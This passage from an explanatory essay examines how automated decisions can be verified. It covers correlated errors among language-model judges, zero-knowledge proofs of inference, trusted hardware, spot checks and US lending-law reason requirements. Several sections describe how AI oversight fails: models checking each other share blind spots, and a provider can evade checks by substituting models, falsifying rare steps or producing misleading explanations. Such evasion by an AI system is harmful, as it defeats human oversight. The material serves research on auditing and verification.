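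Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. This trend seems to continue in the latest models. The three that Hossain and colleagues compared were between 91% and 93% accurate, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

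Adding more models doesn't help much. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, drawn from seven families, on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' errors may be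 reasonable readings.

Three papers from October 2026 find the same pattern in tasks closer to real decisions:

- Law: in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.
- Medicine: *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult real patients. In 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. All seven also missed the same second fracture on one hip image.
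- Agents: in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), 14 systems all had the facts right and still chose a wrong action in the same 141 situations, where chance predicted none. GPT-6.1, which deliberates for longer, was right in 88% of situations overall but only 40% of those 141.

The medical figures come from cases picked to be hard, so they don't show how often a second opinion would fail with ordinary patients. One case in *ClinEdge* also shows that systems can give the same answer for different reasons. All seven chose the correct option, but three had misread the image.

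*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can be a better check on a model's reasoning than a specially trained scoring model. It also identifies a limit, the shared-error floor, which consists of problems that every model gets wrong in the same way, so comparing their answers can't reveal the error. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

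Some apparent shared errors are marking mistakes. Of the six problems that the four models in *LLMs as a Jury* seemed to get wrong together, two had correct answers in an unexpected format. These mistakes matter most for accurate models. If a model seems to be wrong 8% of the time but the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a quarter of the model's errors may not be errors, and every other accurate model will appear to share them. The correlations for the newest models may be somewhat too high, though marking mistakes can't easily explain why the seven medical systems missed the same fracture.

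A verifier who wants a second model can try to pick one that fails differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to do this without knowing any right answers. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink each pair of models' responses together. Texts that share patterns compress better together. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar responses and 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Comparing the meaning of the responses barely helped predict shared wrong answers.

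A weaker model may also be a more independent check. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the small models also made more errors. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok together reached 93.3%.

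Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement. If two systems give different answers to a yes/no question, one must be wrong, however correlated their errors usually are. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a majority vote could not reliably identify the right answer. A bank could send the cases where its models disagree to a human reviewer, who would see many of the errors but not those that all the models share.

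## Proving a computation without disclosing or repeating it

A verifier sometimes can't re-run a decision because the institution keeps its model secret or because repeating the computation takes too much computing power. The institution can instead run the model itself and supply a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the model.

Kroll and colleagues recommend using such proofs to guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that an institution decides every case by the same rule, fixed in advance. Publishing the rule would be simpler, but tax cheats could use published audit criteria to avoid an audit, and a lender may have good reason to protect its formula.

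### Sealing the rule in advance

A *cryptographic commitment* is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A bank could use one like this:

1. The bank writes its lending rule in a file and runs a program that produces a commitment, which is a short string of characters, and an opening key. It keeps the file and the key secret.
2. It publishes the commitment somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
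3. If a court later demands the rule, the bank hands over the file and the key. The court checks that they match the published commitment.

Nobody can work out the rule from the commitment or feasibly find a different file and key that match it. A bank that sealed a discriminatory rule in March therefore can't pass off a neutral one as the original in June.

The commitment fixes what the rule was, but doesn't show that the bank followed it. The bank could also seal a meaningless file, or refuse to open the commitment when asked. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the missing rule, but they would prefer to prevent this situation.

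### Proving one refusal

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the scheme that Kroll and colleagues describe, the institution commits to the rule, the inputs in one case and the decision. It then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed decision.

Suppose the bank keeps the earlier credit formula secret. The score, in hundredths, is 2 for each point of utilisation plus 30 for each missed payment, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 200 or more. The applicant with utilisation of 70 and three missed payments scores 140 + 90 = 230.

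1. Before it takes applications, the bank publishes separate commitments to the 2, the 30 and the 200. Together these are A.
2. When it refuses the applicant, the bank commits to her inputs (B) and to the refusal (C), and gives her the opening keys for both. She confirms that they contain 70, 3 and "refuse".
3. Some types of commitment allow arithmetic on sealed numbers. She multiplies the sealed 2 by 70 and the sealed 30 by 3, adds the results and subtracts the sealed 200. This gives her a commitment to 30, the amount by which her score exceeds the limit, although she can't see the number.
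4. The bank proves that the sealed number isn't negative. It commits to ten binary digits, here 0000011110, and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make the sealed number. No negative number can be written this way.

If her score had been 170, the sealed number would have been −30 and the bank could not have completed the last step. She can also compare A with the commitments other applicants received to confirm that the bank used the same formula for everyone. A journalist who isn't allowed to see her inputs would need a proof that keeps B and C sealed too, which is possible but takes more computation.

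The proof reveals nothing about the formula. But if enough applicants compared their inputs and decisions, they could estimate its weights.

### Proving an explanation

A bank that keeps its model secret could make a decision with one model and explain it with another that appears less objectionable. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this. It works with LIME, an attribution method that generates many cases similar to the applicant's, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation.

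The bank commits to its model before anyone applies. It could also distort the explanation by choosing convenient cases, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which cases LIME uses. The bank then proves that the committed model produced the predictions for those cases and that LIME's weights fit the predictions almost as well as any weights could. A certificate can show how good the fit is without repeating the search for the best weights.

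Yadav and colleagues tested small models: neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests, which combine the votes of five or six decision trees. The three public datasets had between 14 and 23 details per person. These are the averages for the neural networks on a 64-processor server, with 300 invented cases per explanation:

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
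| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Even the slowest version of ordinary LIME took only about a minute and a half. If the model refuses the applicant and all the similar cases, LIME has no difference to explain. BorderLIME therefore first looks for a nearby case that the model would approve and builds the explanation around that one. Its explanations matched the model's behaviour at least as well as LIME's.

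A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but LIME's explanation may still be a poor description of that model. In the earlier model with a bent line, the score rose with utilisation up to 60 and then fell. If LIME's cases range from 30 to 70, its explanation may be that higher utilisation raises the score. An applicant at 70 who cut her utilisation to 60 on that advice would get a higher, and therefore worse, score.

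Yadav and colleagues also warn that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. If the bank committed to that model, every proof would pass. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model.

### Proving what a language model did

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying and adding, and the *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check an enormous sum without adding it up. For a tiny example, take

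f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy

The bank claims that the four values of f with x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 15.

1. The bank adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 5x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 15, and they do (5 + 10).
2. She picks a random x, say 4, where the bank's expression gives 25. The bank sends f(4, y) = 9 + 7y, and she checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 25 (9 + 16).
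3. She picks a random y, say 6, which gives 51. She works out f(4, 6) from the original formula, gets 51 and accepts the claim.

To pass off a false total, the bank would have to send a false expression in some round. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random value from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the false expression. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In a real proof the model is secret, and the verifier gets the last value from a commitment.

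The prover's work is far heavier. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, it has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using exact arithmetic on whole numbers that AI chips aren't designed for. They measured some systems themselves and collected developers' figures for others:

| System | Task | Speed of proving | Time relative to the ordinary computation |
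|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds | 341 times |
| zkLLM | The same layer, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds | 249 times |
| DeepProve | Answers from GPT-2 and Gemma 3, up to 270 million parameters | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 24 to about 1,000 times |
| Attestable | Answers from Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | Not given |

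The zkLLM rows are Xia and colleagues' measurements, and the others come from the developers. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, so proving a full pass over 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size, so proving time depends on the set-up.

A model makes one pass for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving 2,000 passes separately with zkLLM would take about 18 days on a 13-billion-parameter model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the finished answer as a whole, and a verifier can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues ran the software and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 its developers had reported. But the models involved are very small by 2026 standards.

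Attestable's claim would change the situation if it held up. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an IT company's August 2026 review of the evidence, points out that the start-up called its figures alpha results, didn't name its proof system and had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system intended to let a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. A customer could then tell if a routing service had secretly substituted another model to save money.

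This overhead matters less for disputed decisions than for chatbots. Xia and colleagues suggest committing to computations as they happen and proving them only on demand or for a random sample. If a loan decision takes two seconds to compute, a proof that takes 300 times as long would be ready in ten minutes, which is acceptable for one complaint. The bank would still have to keep the model and the inputs until the proof is finished.

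The proof also has to cover the computation that the bank actually used. Provers usually convert a model's decimals to whole numbers, which lowered the accuracy of Yadav and colleagues' networks by about 1%. If a bank decides with the original model but runs the proof on the converted one, the two may disagree on a close case such as Case 2270. Proof software can also fail to establish which model ran. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, the code did not tie the model's weights to the claim, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

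### Attested hardware and spot checks

Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the computer's owner can't normally see into or alter. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved model can check the signature and conclude that this model ran.

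Running a computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes much less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof. In simulations, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) kept 99% of the throughput of an ordinary central server. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, uses the same kind of hardware to test a model on an auditor's private questions without revealing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

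However, the verifier has to trust the chip. noze notes that NVIDIA's security guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters when a bank under investigation runs the model in its own building, because the bank then has physical access to the evidence. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* adds zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen computations to guard against attacks on the hardware.

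Spot checks don't need special chips. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation before the verifier chooses which ones to inspect. The provider then reveals those values, and the verifier recalculates them. With the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The evidence was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB for zkLLM.

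Part of that bulk is the model's weights, which the provider has to reveal for each step the verifier inspects. A spot check therefore suits an auditor bound by confidentiality better than a rejected applicant.

Spot checks can also miss things. If a provider falsifies a share f of the steps and the verifier checks k of them at random, her chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

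A verifier who checks 300 steps at random has a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsified 1% of the steps, but only a 3% chance if it falsified one in 10,000. A provider that swapped in a smaller model would have to falsify nearly every step, so the verifier would catch it almost immediately. But a bank that wants to refuse one applicant may need to alter only the last step, so the verifier should always check that step.

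*VeriLLM* (2025) lets any number of verifiers re-run randomly chosen parts of a computation and challenge any mismatch. If necessary, a zero-knowledge proof settles the dispute. A single honest verifier can expose a cheat if she checks enough of the computation.

### True inputs, lawful rules and correct predictions

None of these methods can show that a prediction is right. A proof or an attested chip can show that the bank's model calculated an applicant's risk of default as 14%, but not that 14% is accurate.

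These methods also do not establish that the rule is lawful, although a zero-knowledge proof can cover some legal requirements. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. Someone must first decide that this is the right test. The proof would pass even if the model inferred her gender from her shopping, because the test changes only her recorded gender, not her purchases.

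False inputs are as easy to seal as true ones. The refused applicant can check her own record, but not everyone else's. Kroll and colleagues discuss this problem in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The State Department's software drew new random numbers on every run, so nobody could reproduce the draw, and some applicants suspected favouritism.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its software and the list of applications, take its random seed partly from a public ceremony, and prove that these produce the announced winners. This would stop officials from repeating the draw until a favourite won. But officials could still add invented applicants to the list and give any places those applicants won to people of their choice. Kroll and colleagues say it is technically difficult to prove that the list contains no extra entries,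 and they point to research on secure voting for methods.

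## When explanation and reproduction can replace each other

An explanation and a re-run can each replace the other as evidence, but only under certain conditions. A bank facing a complaint would rather supply one than both. Writing down reasons is usually cheap, while keeping an old model working for years is expensive. But if nobody at the bank can say why the model refused someone, the bank may prefer to offer a re-run.

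### When an explanation can replace a re-run

Three conditions have to hold:

- The stated facts and the stated rule allow only one result.
- The verifier can confirm the facts independently of the institution.
- The verifier can work out the result from them.

The invented benefit met these conditions when the letter set out the whole calculation. Another invented case shows why each condition is needed. A tax office charges a penalty of 1% of the unpaid tax for every full month that a return is late. It writes to a man who owed 4,000 and filed three months late, charging him 120. He knows what he owed, has a dated receipt for the return and can look up the rule. He would learn nothing more about whether he owes 120 by re-running the office's program. If the program returned a different figure, the program would be wrong and he would still owe 120.

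Suppose instead that the rule allows between 1% and 3% a month, "depending on the circumstances". Penalties of 120, 240 and 360 would all be consistent with the letter, so he can't tell how the office arrived at his unless someone runs the program. Explanations of learned models usually have the same problem, because a short list of the main factors is compatible with many different scores.

If he has lost his receipt, he can check the arithmetic but not the filing date, because a re-run would only repeat the same date. To check the date, he needs other evidence, such as a post office record.

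If the rule fills 200 pages of tax law, he probably can't work out the penalty himself, but an accountant could. Whether the letter can replace a re-run therefore depends on who is verifying the decision.

Like any certificate, a letter that meets all three conditions doesn't show where the answer came from. The taxpayer has little reason to care, but an auditor who has to confirm that the authorised program made every decision still needs a re-run or a reliable log. The office might also penalise late filers in one district but not in another. Every letter it sent would be correct, and only a comparison with people who received no letter would reveal the unequal treatment.

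### When a re-run can replace an explanation

A verifier can use reproduction to answer the questions an explanation is meant to answer if the original system and inputs survive and she is allowed to change the inputs. An identical re-run gives no reasons, but she can find them by changing the inputs and running the system again. To learn why two similar applicants got different decisions, for example, she can copy details from one file into the other until the decision changes.

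Han tested stated reasons this way in Case 2270, where the original credit model had put the applicant's risk just above the threshold for denial. Han ran the preserved model three times, changing only one factor each time. Each change brought the estimated risk below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, as the stated reasons implied.

This was an easy test to pass. The estimate was so close to the threshold that a modest improvement in any influential factor would have been enough, and the result doesn't show which factor mattered most. The model was also a logistic regression, whose weights anyone with the file can read. The test clearly demonstrates the method but is little evidence of how well it would work on a language model.

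When two factors are each enough for a refusal, the verifier has to change them together to see any effect. With five inputs she has 31 combinations to try, and with twenty she has more than a million. She needs some idea of which to try first, and the bank's stated reasons can provide one even if she doesn't trust them.

Few applicants will get this kind of access to a bank's model. A regulator or an independent expert can run the tests for them, but they will then need the tester to explain the results, so the re-run replaces the bank's explanation with the tester's.

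### How explanations reduce the number of tests

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyzes how much explanations can reduce the testing an auditor has to do. In its setup, an auditor wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to one feature, such as gender. She sends made-up applicants to the model's owner, who returns a decision and an explanation of an agreed type for each.

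Without explanations, an auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in gender until one pair gets different decisions. If 1% of such pairs would get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

If the model is linear and the explanation is the closest counterfactual, she needs only one query. The shortest route from a refusal to an approval changes each input in proportion to its weight, so an input with no weight stays the same. Suppose the invented credit formula secretly adds 0.1 for women:

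score = 0.02 × utilisation + 0.3 × missed payments + 0.1 × (1 if a woman, 0 if a man)

A woman with utilisation of 70 and three missed payments scores 2.4, and the bank refuses anyone at 2.0 or above. Her closest counterfactual has utilisation of about 69.9, 1.8 missed payments and a gender value of 0.6. This is absurd as advice to her, but the auditor can infer from it that gender has a weight, because otherwise its value would have stayed at 1.

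The result depends on the counterfactual being exact and able to take any value. If a bank suggested only realistic changes, such as paying down a credit card, the applicant would get better advice but the auditor would learn much less.

Another type of explanation, an *anchor*, describes a range of similar cases that get the same decision. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For example, if a bank refuses everyone with utilisation above 60, it could truthfully tell an applicant at 70 that it also refuses everyone between 70 and 90, which doesn't help the auditor find the cut-off. But on a census dataset, the anchors that Yadav and colleagues considered typical more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model's weights to a given accuracy.

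For a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, the explanation is the path a case took. If the path includes a question about gender, the auditor has her answer. Otherwise, she alters the case so that it branches off somewhere along the path, and looks at the new one. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 audits of each tree:

| Data and feature | Points in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
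|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All of these trees used the feature. An auditor may need to explore a whole tree to establish that it never uses the feature, so clearing a bank that doesn't use it can take far more queries than catching one that does.

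These savings depend on the model's owner being honest. If the owner answers every query with a model other than the one that makes the real decisions, the auditor can't detect it from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party, and the commitments described earlier would also help. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to check the explanations too, which can take more queries than they save. Ignoring constant factors, checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1 percentage point takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 queries, while random testing for a factor that affects 1% of pairs takes about 1/0.01 = 100. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects false explanations to test the model without anchors.

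### Which check finds which fault

The table compares how well five checks detect six kinds of fault in a decision. "Sometimes" means the check can reveal the fault but could easily miss it.

| Fault | Explanation | Identical re-run | Re-run with changed inputs | Independent rederivation | Outcome evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Yes, if it states the input | No | No | Yes, with fresh evidence | Rarely |
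| Altered output | Only with the full calculation | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Unapproved version | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Forbidden factor | Only if it names the factor | No | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Unjustified rule | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong prediction | Rarely | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, over many cases |

Re-running a decision with identical inputs reliably detects only an altered output. A re-run with changed inputs also detects this, because the verifier has to run the unchanged case first for comparison, but it doesn't detect a wrong input. For example, the verifier can test whether a different income would change the payment, but she can't learn from this which income is true.

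Independently rederiving a decision is a weaker check on whether its output was altered than it may seem. If a second system's answer differs from the record, someone may have changed the result, or the two systems may just judge the case differently.

Re-running one case is a poor way to detect an unapproved version, because two versions of a model may agree on nearly every case. An auditor is much more likely to detect one by re-running a sample of decisions. If the versions differ as rarely as they did in Han's credit data, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one mismatch in 100 decisions and a 97% chance in 300. With a signed record of which model ran, she could determine the version directly.

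Changing a forbidden factor usually reveals its effect. But if the model infers gender from other details, the verifier has to change those as well, and people may disagree about which ones count. Follow-up data can help. If women who get loans repay them more often than men do, the bank may be holding women to a higher standard, although the two groups could also differ in other ways. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in US cases about jury selection, jobs or housing, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself.

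### Why knowing a rule doesn't justify it

Explanations and re-runs with changed inputs can both reveal an unjustified rule, but someone still has to recognise that it is unjustified. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people often treat as one. A model is *inscrutable* if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and *nonintuitive* if they can understand the rules but the statistical patterns behind them make no intuitive sense. Describing the rules solves only the first problem.

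Suppose an auditor changes one input at a time and finds that a bank's model gives a worse score to anyone who applies between midnight and 4 a.m. She now knows the rule exactly. People who apply at night may in fact default more often, but the rule may also penalise nurses and others who work night shifts.

Selbst and Barocas argue that when people are given a description of a rule, they usually judge it by intuition. This works for rules that are obviously good or bad, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have thought of, and intuition helps little with those. They propose looking at how the developers built the model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. In this example, records of that process might show whether anyone had checked what the time of application was a proxy for.

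Such records are useful, but the people who write them have an interest in looking careful, and a careful team can still choose a bad rule. Outcome evidence can show whether night-time applicants default more often, but re-running the decision cannot settle the legal and moral question of whether the bank may hold that against a nurse.

### Checking a prediction through other predictions

A wrong prediction is the hardest fault to find in a single case, because the outcome may not be known for years. Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, suggest having the system make additional predictions that people can check immediately. For example, a model that predicts a mental illness from a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor knows but the model was not given. If the model gets both right, the doctor has more reason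 to trust the diagnosis.

Patil and Heinrichs don't claim that this proves the diagnosis, since the model could be wrong about everything, but they think that is very unlikely if the predictions are somewhat independent. But independence also weakens the check. If the diagnosis is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to errors about sex, it is still right only 90% of the time when the model gets the sex right.

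The check works to the extent that errors in predicting the patient's sex and errors in diagnosis occur together. Suppose 90% of diagnoses are right, and the model gets the sex right in 99% of those cases but only 60% of the others. A correct prediction of sex then raises the chance that the diagnosis is correct from 90% to 0.891 / (0.891 + 0.06) = 93.7%. The check should therefore be good at catching a corrupted scan or one from the wrong patient, which would spoil every prediction, but much worse at catching a mistake about the illness alone.

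Patil and Heinrichs also suggest that predicting sex could guard against sex bias. That seems doubtful, because a model trained to recognise a patient's sex has the information it needs to discriminate. Their other proposal, checking that the model can't predict a characteristic better than chance, fits better for characteristics that should play no part in the decision.

The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which extra predictions suit which diagnosis, that adding them could make the main prediction less accurate, and that a badly designed version would be a gimmick. It offers the method as a complement to explanation for systems that may be too complex to explain.

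### How the two kinds of evidence add up

An institution also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Han's Verifiability Gap measures any shortfall. The verification available, V, depends on the strength of the explanation, E, and of the reproduction, R:

gap = max(0, required − V(E, R))

Han doesn't give a formula for V. The standard of evidence determines whether the verifier needs an explanation, a reproduction or both. At one limit, either is enough, and V is the larger of E and R because only the stronger one counts. At the other, the verifier needs both, and V is the smaller of the two. The table uses an invented scale from 0 to 10 and a requirement of 6.

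| What the bank kept | E | R | Gap if either is enough | Gap if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, but not the old model | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| The old model, but poor reasons | 1 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Mediocre reasons and a partial re-run | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A bank can't tell from its own records whether its evidence has a gap unless it knows which standard a future auditor will apply. If the auditor will want both explanation and reproduction, money spent on improving the stronger of the two is wasted.

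The two limiting cases also treat E and R as separate, when losing the old model can weaken both. Han defines the strength of an explanation as

E = coverage × faithfulness

Coverage is the share of the relevant steps that the bank recorded, and faithfulness is how far someone has validated that the records describe what produced the decision. A bank that records 90% of the steps but has no validated link between them and the decision scores 0.9 × 0 = 0. In Case 2270, validating the reasons required the original model. A bank that deletes such a model can no longer re-run the decision or test its explanation. The tax penalty doesn't have this problem, because the taxpayer can check the letter without the program.

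Han offers three ways to close a gap: give the system less authority, record more of what caused its decisions, or preserve what a re-run needs. Recording causes is largely up to the bank, whereas preserving a rented model may depend on its provider. Banks would therefore find it convenient if good explanations could make up for lost models, but nobody has tested whether they can. Han's studies measured reproducibility but not explainability. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in past decisions, giving some auditors the explanations, others a working re-run and others both, and counting the faults each group found.

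Whether an explanation is required also varies. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that explanations take time that people could spend on other work. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. In their account, society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. That reason could be a suspicious input, a strange result or a decision-maker with something to gain.

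Explanations, guarantees about how a system works, and statistics about its results are all ways to hold a decision-maker responsible. The law sometimes does not require reasons. Under US product liability law, for example, someone injured by a badly designed product can win compensation without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. A similar rule for automated decisions would make compensation easier to win, but someone refused a loan would still need an explanation to learn what to change.

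### Whether people face a lower standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object that critics expect more transparency from machines than people can provide. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes within seconds and later give a respectable financial reason. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it. Both give reasons, but nobody can inspect the thinking that led to the decision.

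The objection has practical consequences. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee opposed the use of any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such demands would exclude accurate systems in favour of simpler ones, or in favour of people who are no easier to inspect. They support a right to an explanation, but think the explanation should give the kind of reasons people give each other rather than describe a model's inner workings.

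People may underestimate how opaque human decisions are. Emma Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues studied why people want more transparency from algorithms and attributed it to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises and rejects the argument. The premises are that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

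Hill's second premise is the weaker one. If loan officers hide their prejudices, that is a reason to check the officers more carefully, not to check machines less. The stakes can also differ, because a prejudiced officer harms the people whose files reach her desk, while a fault in a widely used model can affect every applicant at several banks.

Machines can also be tested in ways that people can't. An auditor can't give a loan officer last month's file with only the applicant's gender changed and expect a fresh decision, because the officer may remember the case or guess the purpose. With a preserved model, the auditor can repeat this test as often as she likes. Requiring a bank to allow such tests holds the model to a higher standard than a loan officer, but the model doesn't have to be simple or interpretable. An accurate model that nobody can fully explain could meet the standard, provided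 the bank has kept it.

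## Lending and bank supervision

A US bank that refuses someone a loan may have to justify itself to two verifiers, the applicant and a bank examiner. The applicant has a legal right to the reasons, and she usually checks them using only the bank's letter and her knowledge of her own finances. The examiner, who works for a regulator, can inspect the bank's records and question its staff. The examiner mostly wants to know how the bank's system produces decisions and whether it works across thousands of applicants.

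### Reasons for the applicant

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Under Regulation B, it can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The bank with the invented credit model therefore has to name its applicant's credit utilisation and missed payments, not just tell her that she scored 2.3 when the limit was 2.0.

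Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender states must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason. A lender that refused a car loan because of the car's age must give that reason even if the applicant can't see how the car's age relates to repayment. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

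The law therefore requires a faithful explanation but not a detailed one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating how many years it has on file or how many would have been enough. Likewise, a letter can cite missed payments without saying that the bank counted three.

The benefit letter in the first example exposed the clerk's error because it stated the claimant's income. The refused borrower may have to find the equivalent figure herself. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, and she then has 60 days to request a free copy. If the report shows three missed payments and she missed only one, she can dispute the error.

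She can't check much else. The letter doesn't have to include the weights or the cut-off, so she can't work out how far to reduce her credit utilisation. She also can't tell whether the bank used a forbidden factor, or whether the reasons it gave were the principal ones. Lenders have some freedom in choosing those reasons, because the commentary lets them compare an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and that choice can change which reason comes first.

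### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied the duty to machine learning in two circulars. In the first, from May 2022, it took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. It also warned that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, so a lender that uses such a method must be able to check its accuracy.

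The second circular, from September 2023, dealt with the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample form. A lender can't tick the nearest reason if the true one isn't listed. For example, if a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should tell him what kind of business or purchase led to the cut.

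The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, because the circulars only interpreted existing duties. A court can still interpret the statute's words "specific reasons" the same way. But a lender with an opaque model can now argue more easily that approximate reasons are good enough, because the CFPB has withdrawn its most direct statements to the contrary.

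Bank regulators still treated the duty as binding in November 2026. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, under new guidance, examiners rate an AI system partly on whether its output can be traced to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. The guidance also confirms that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

### What supervisors ask about a model

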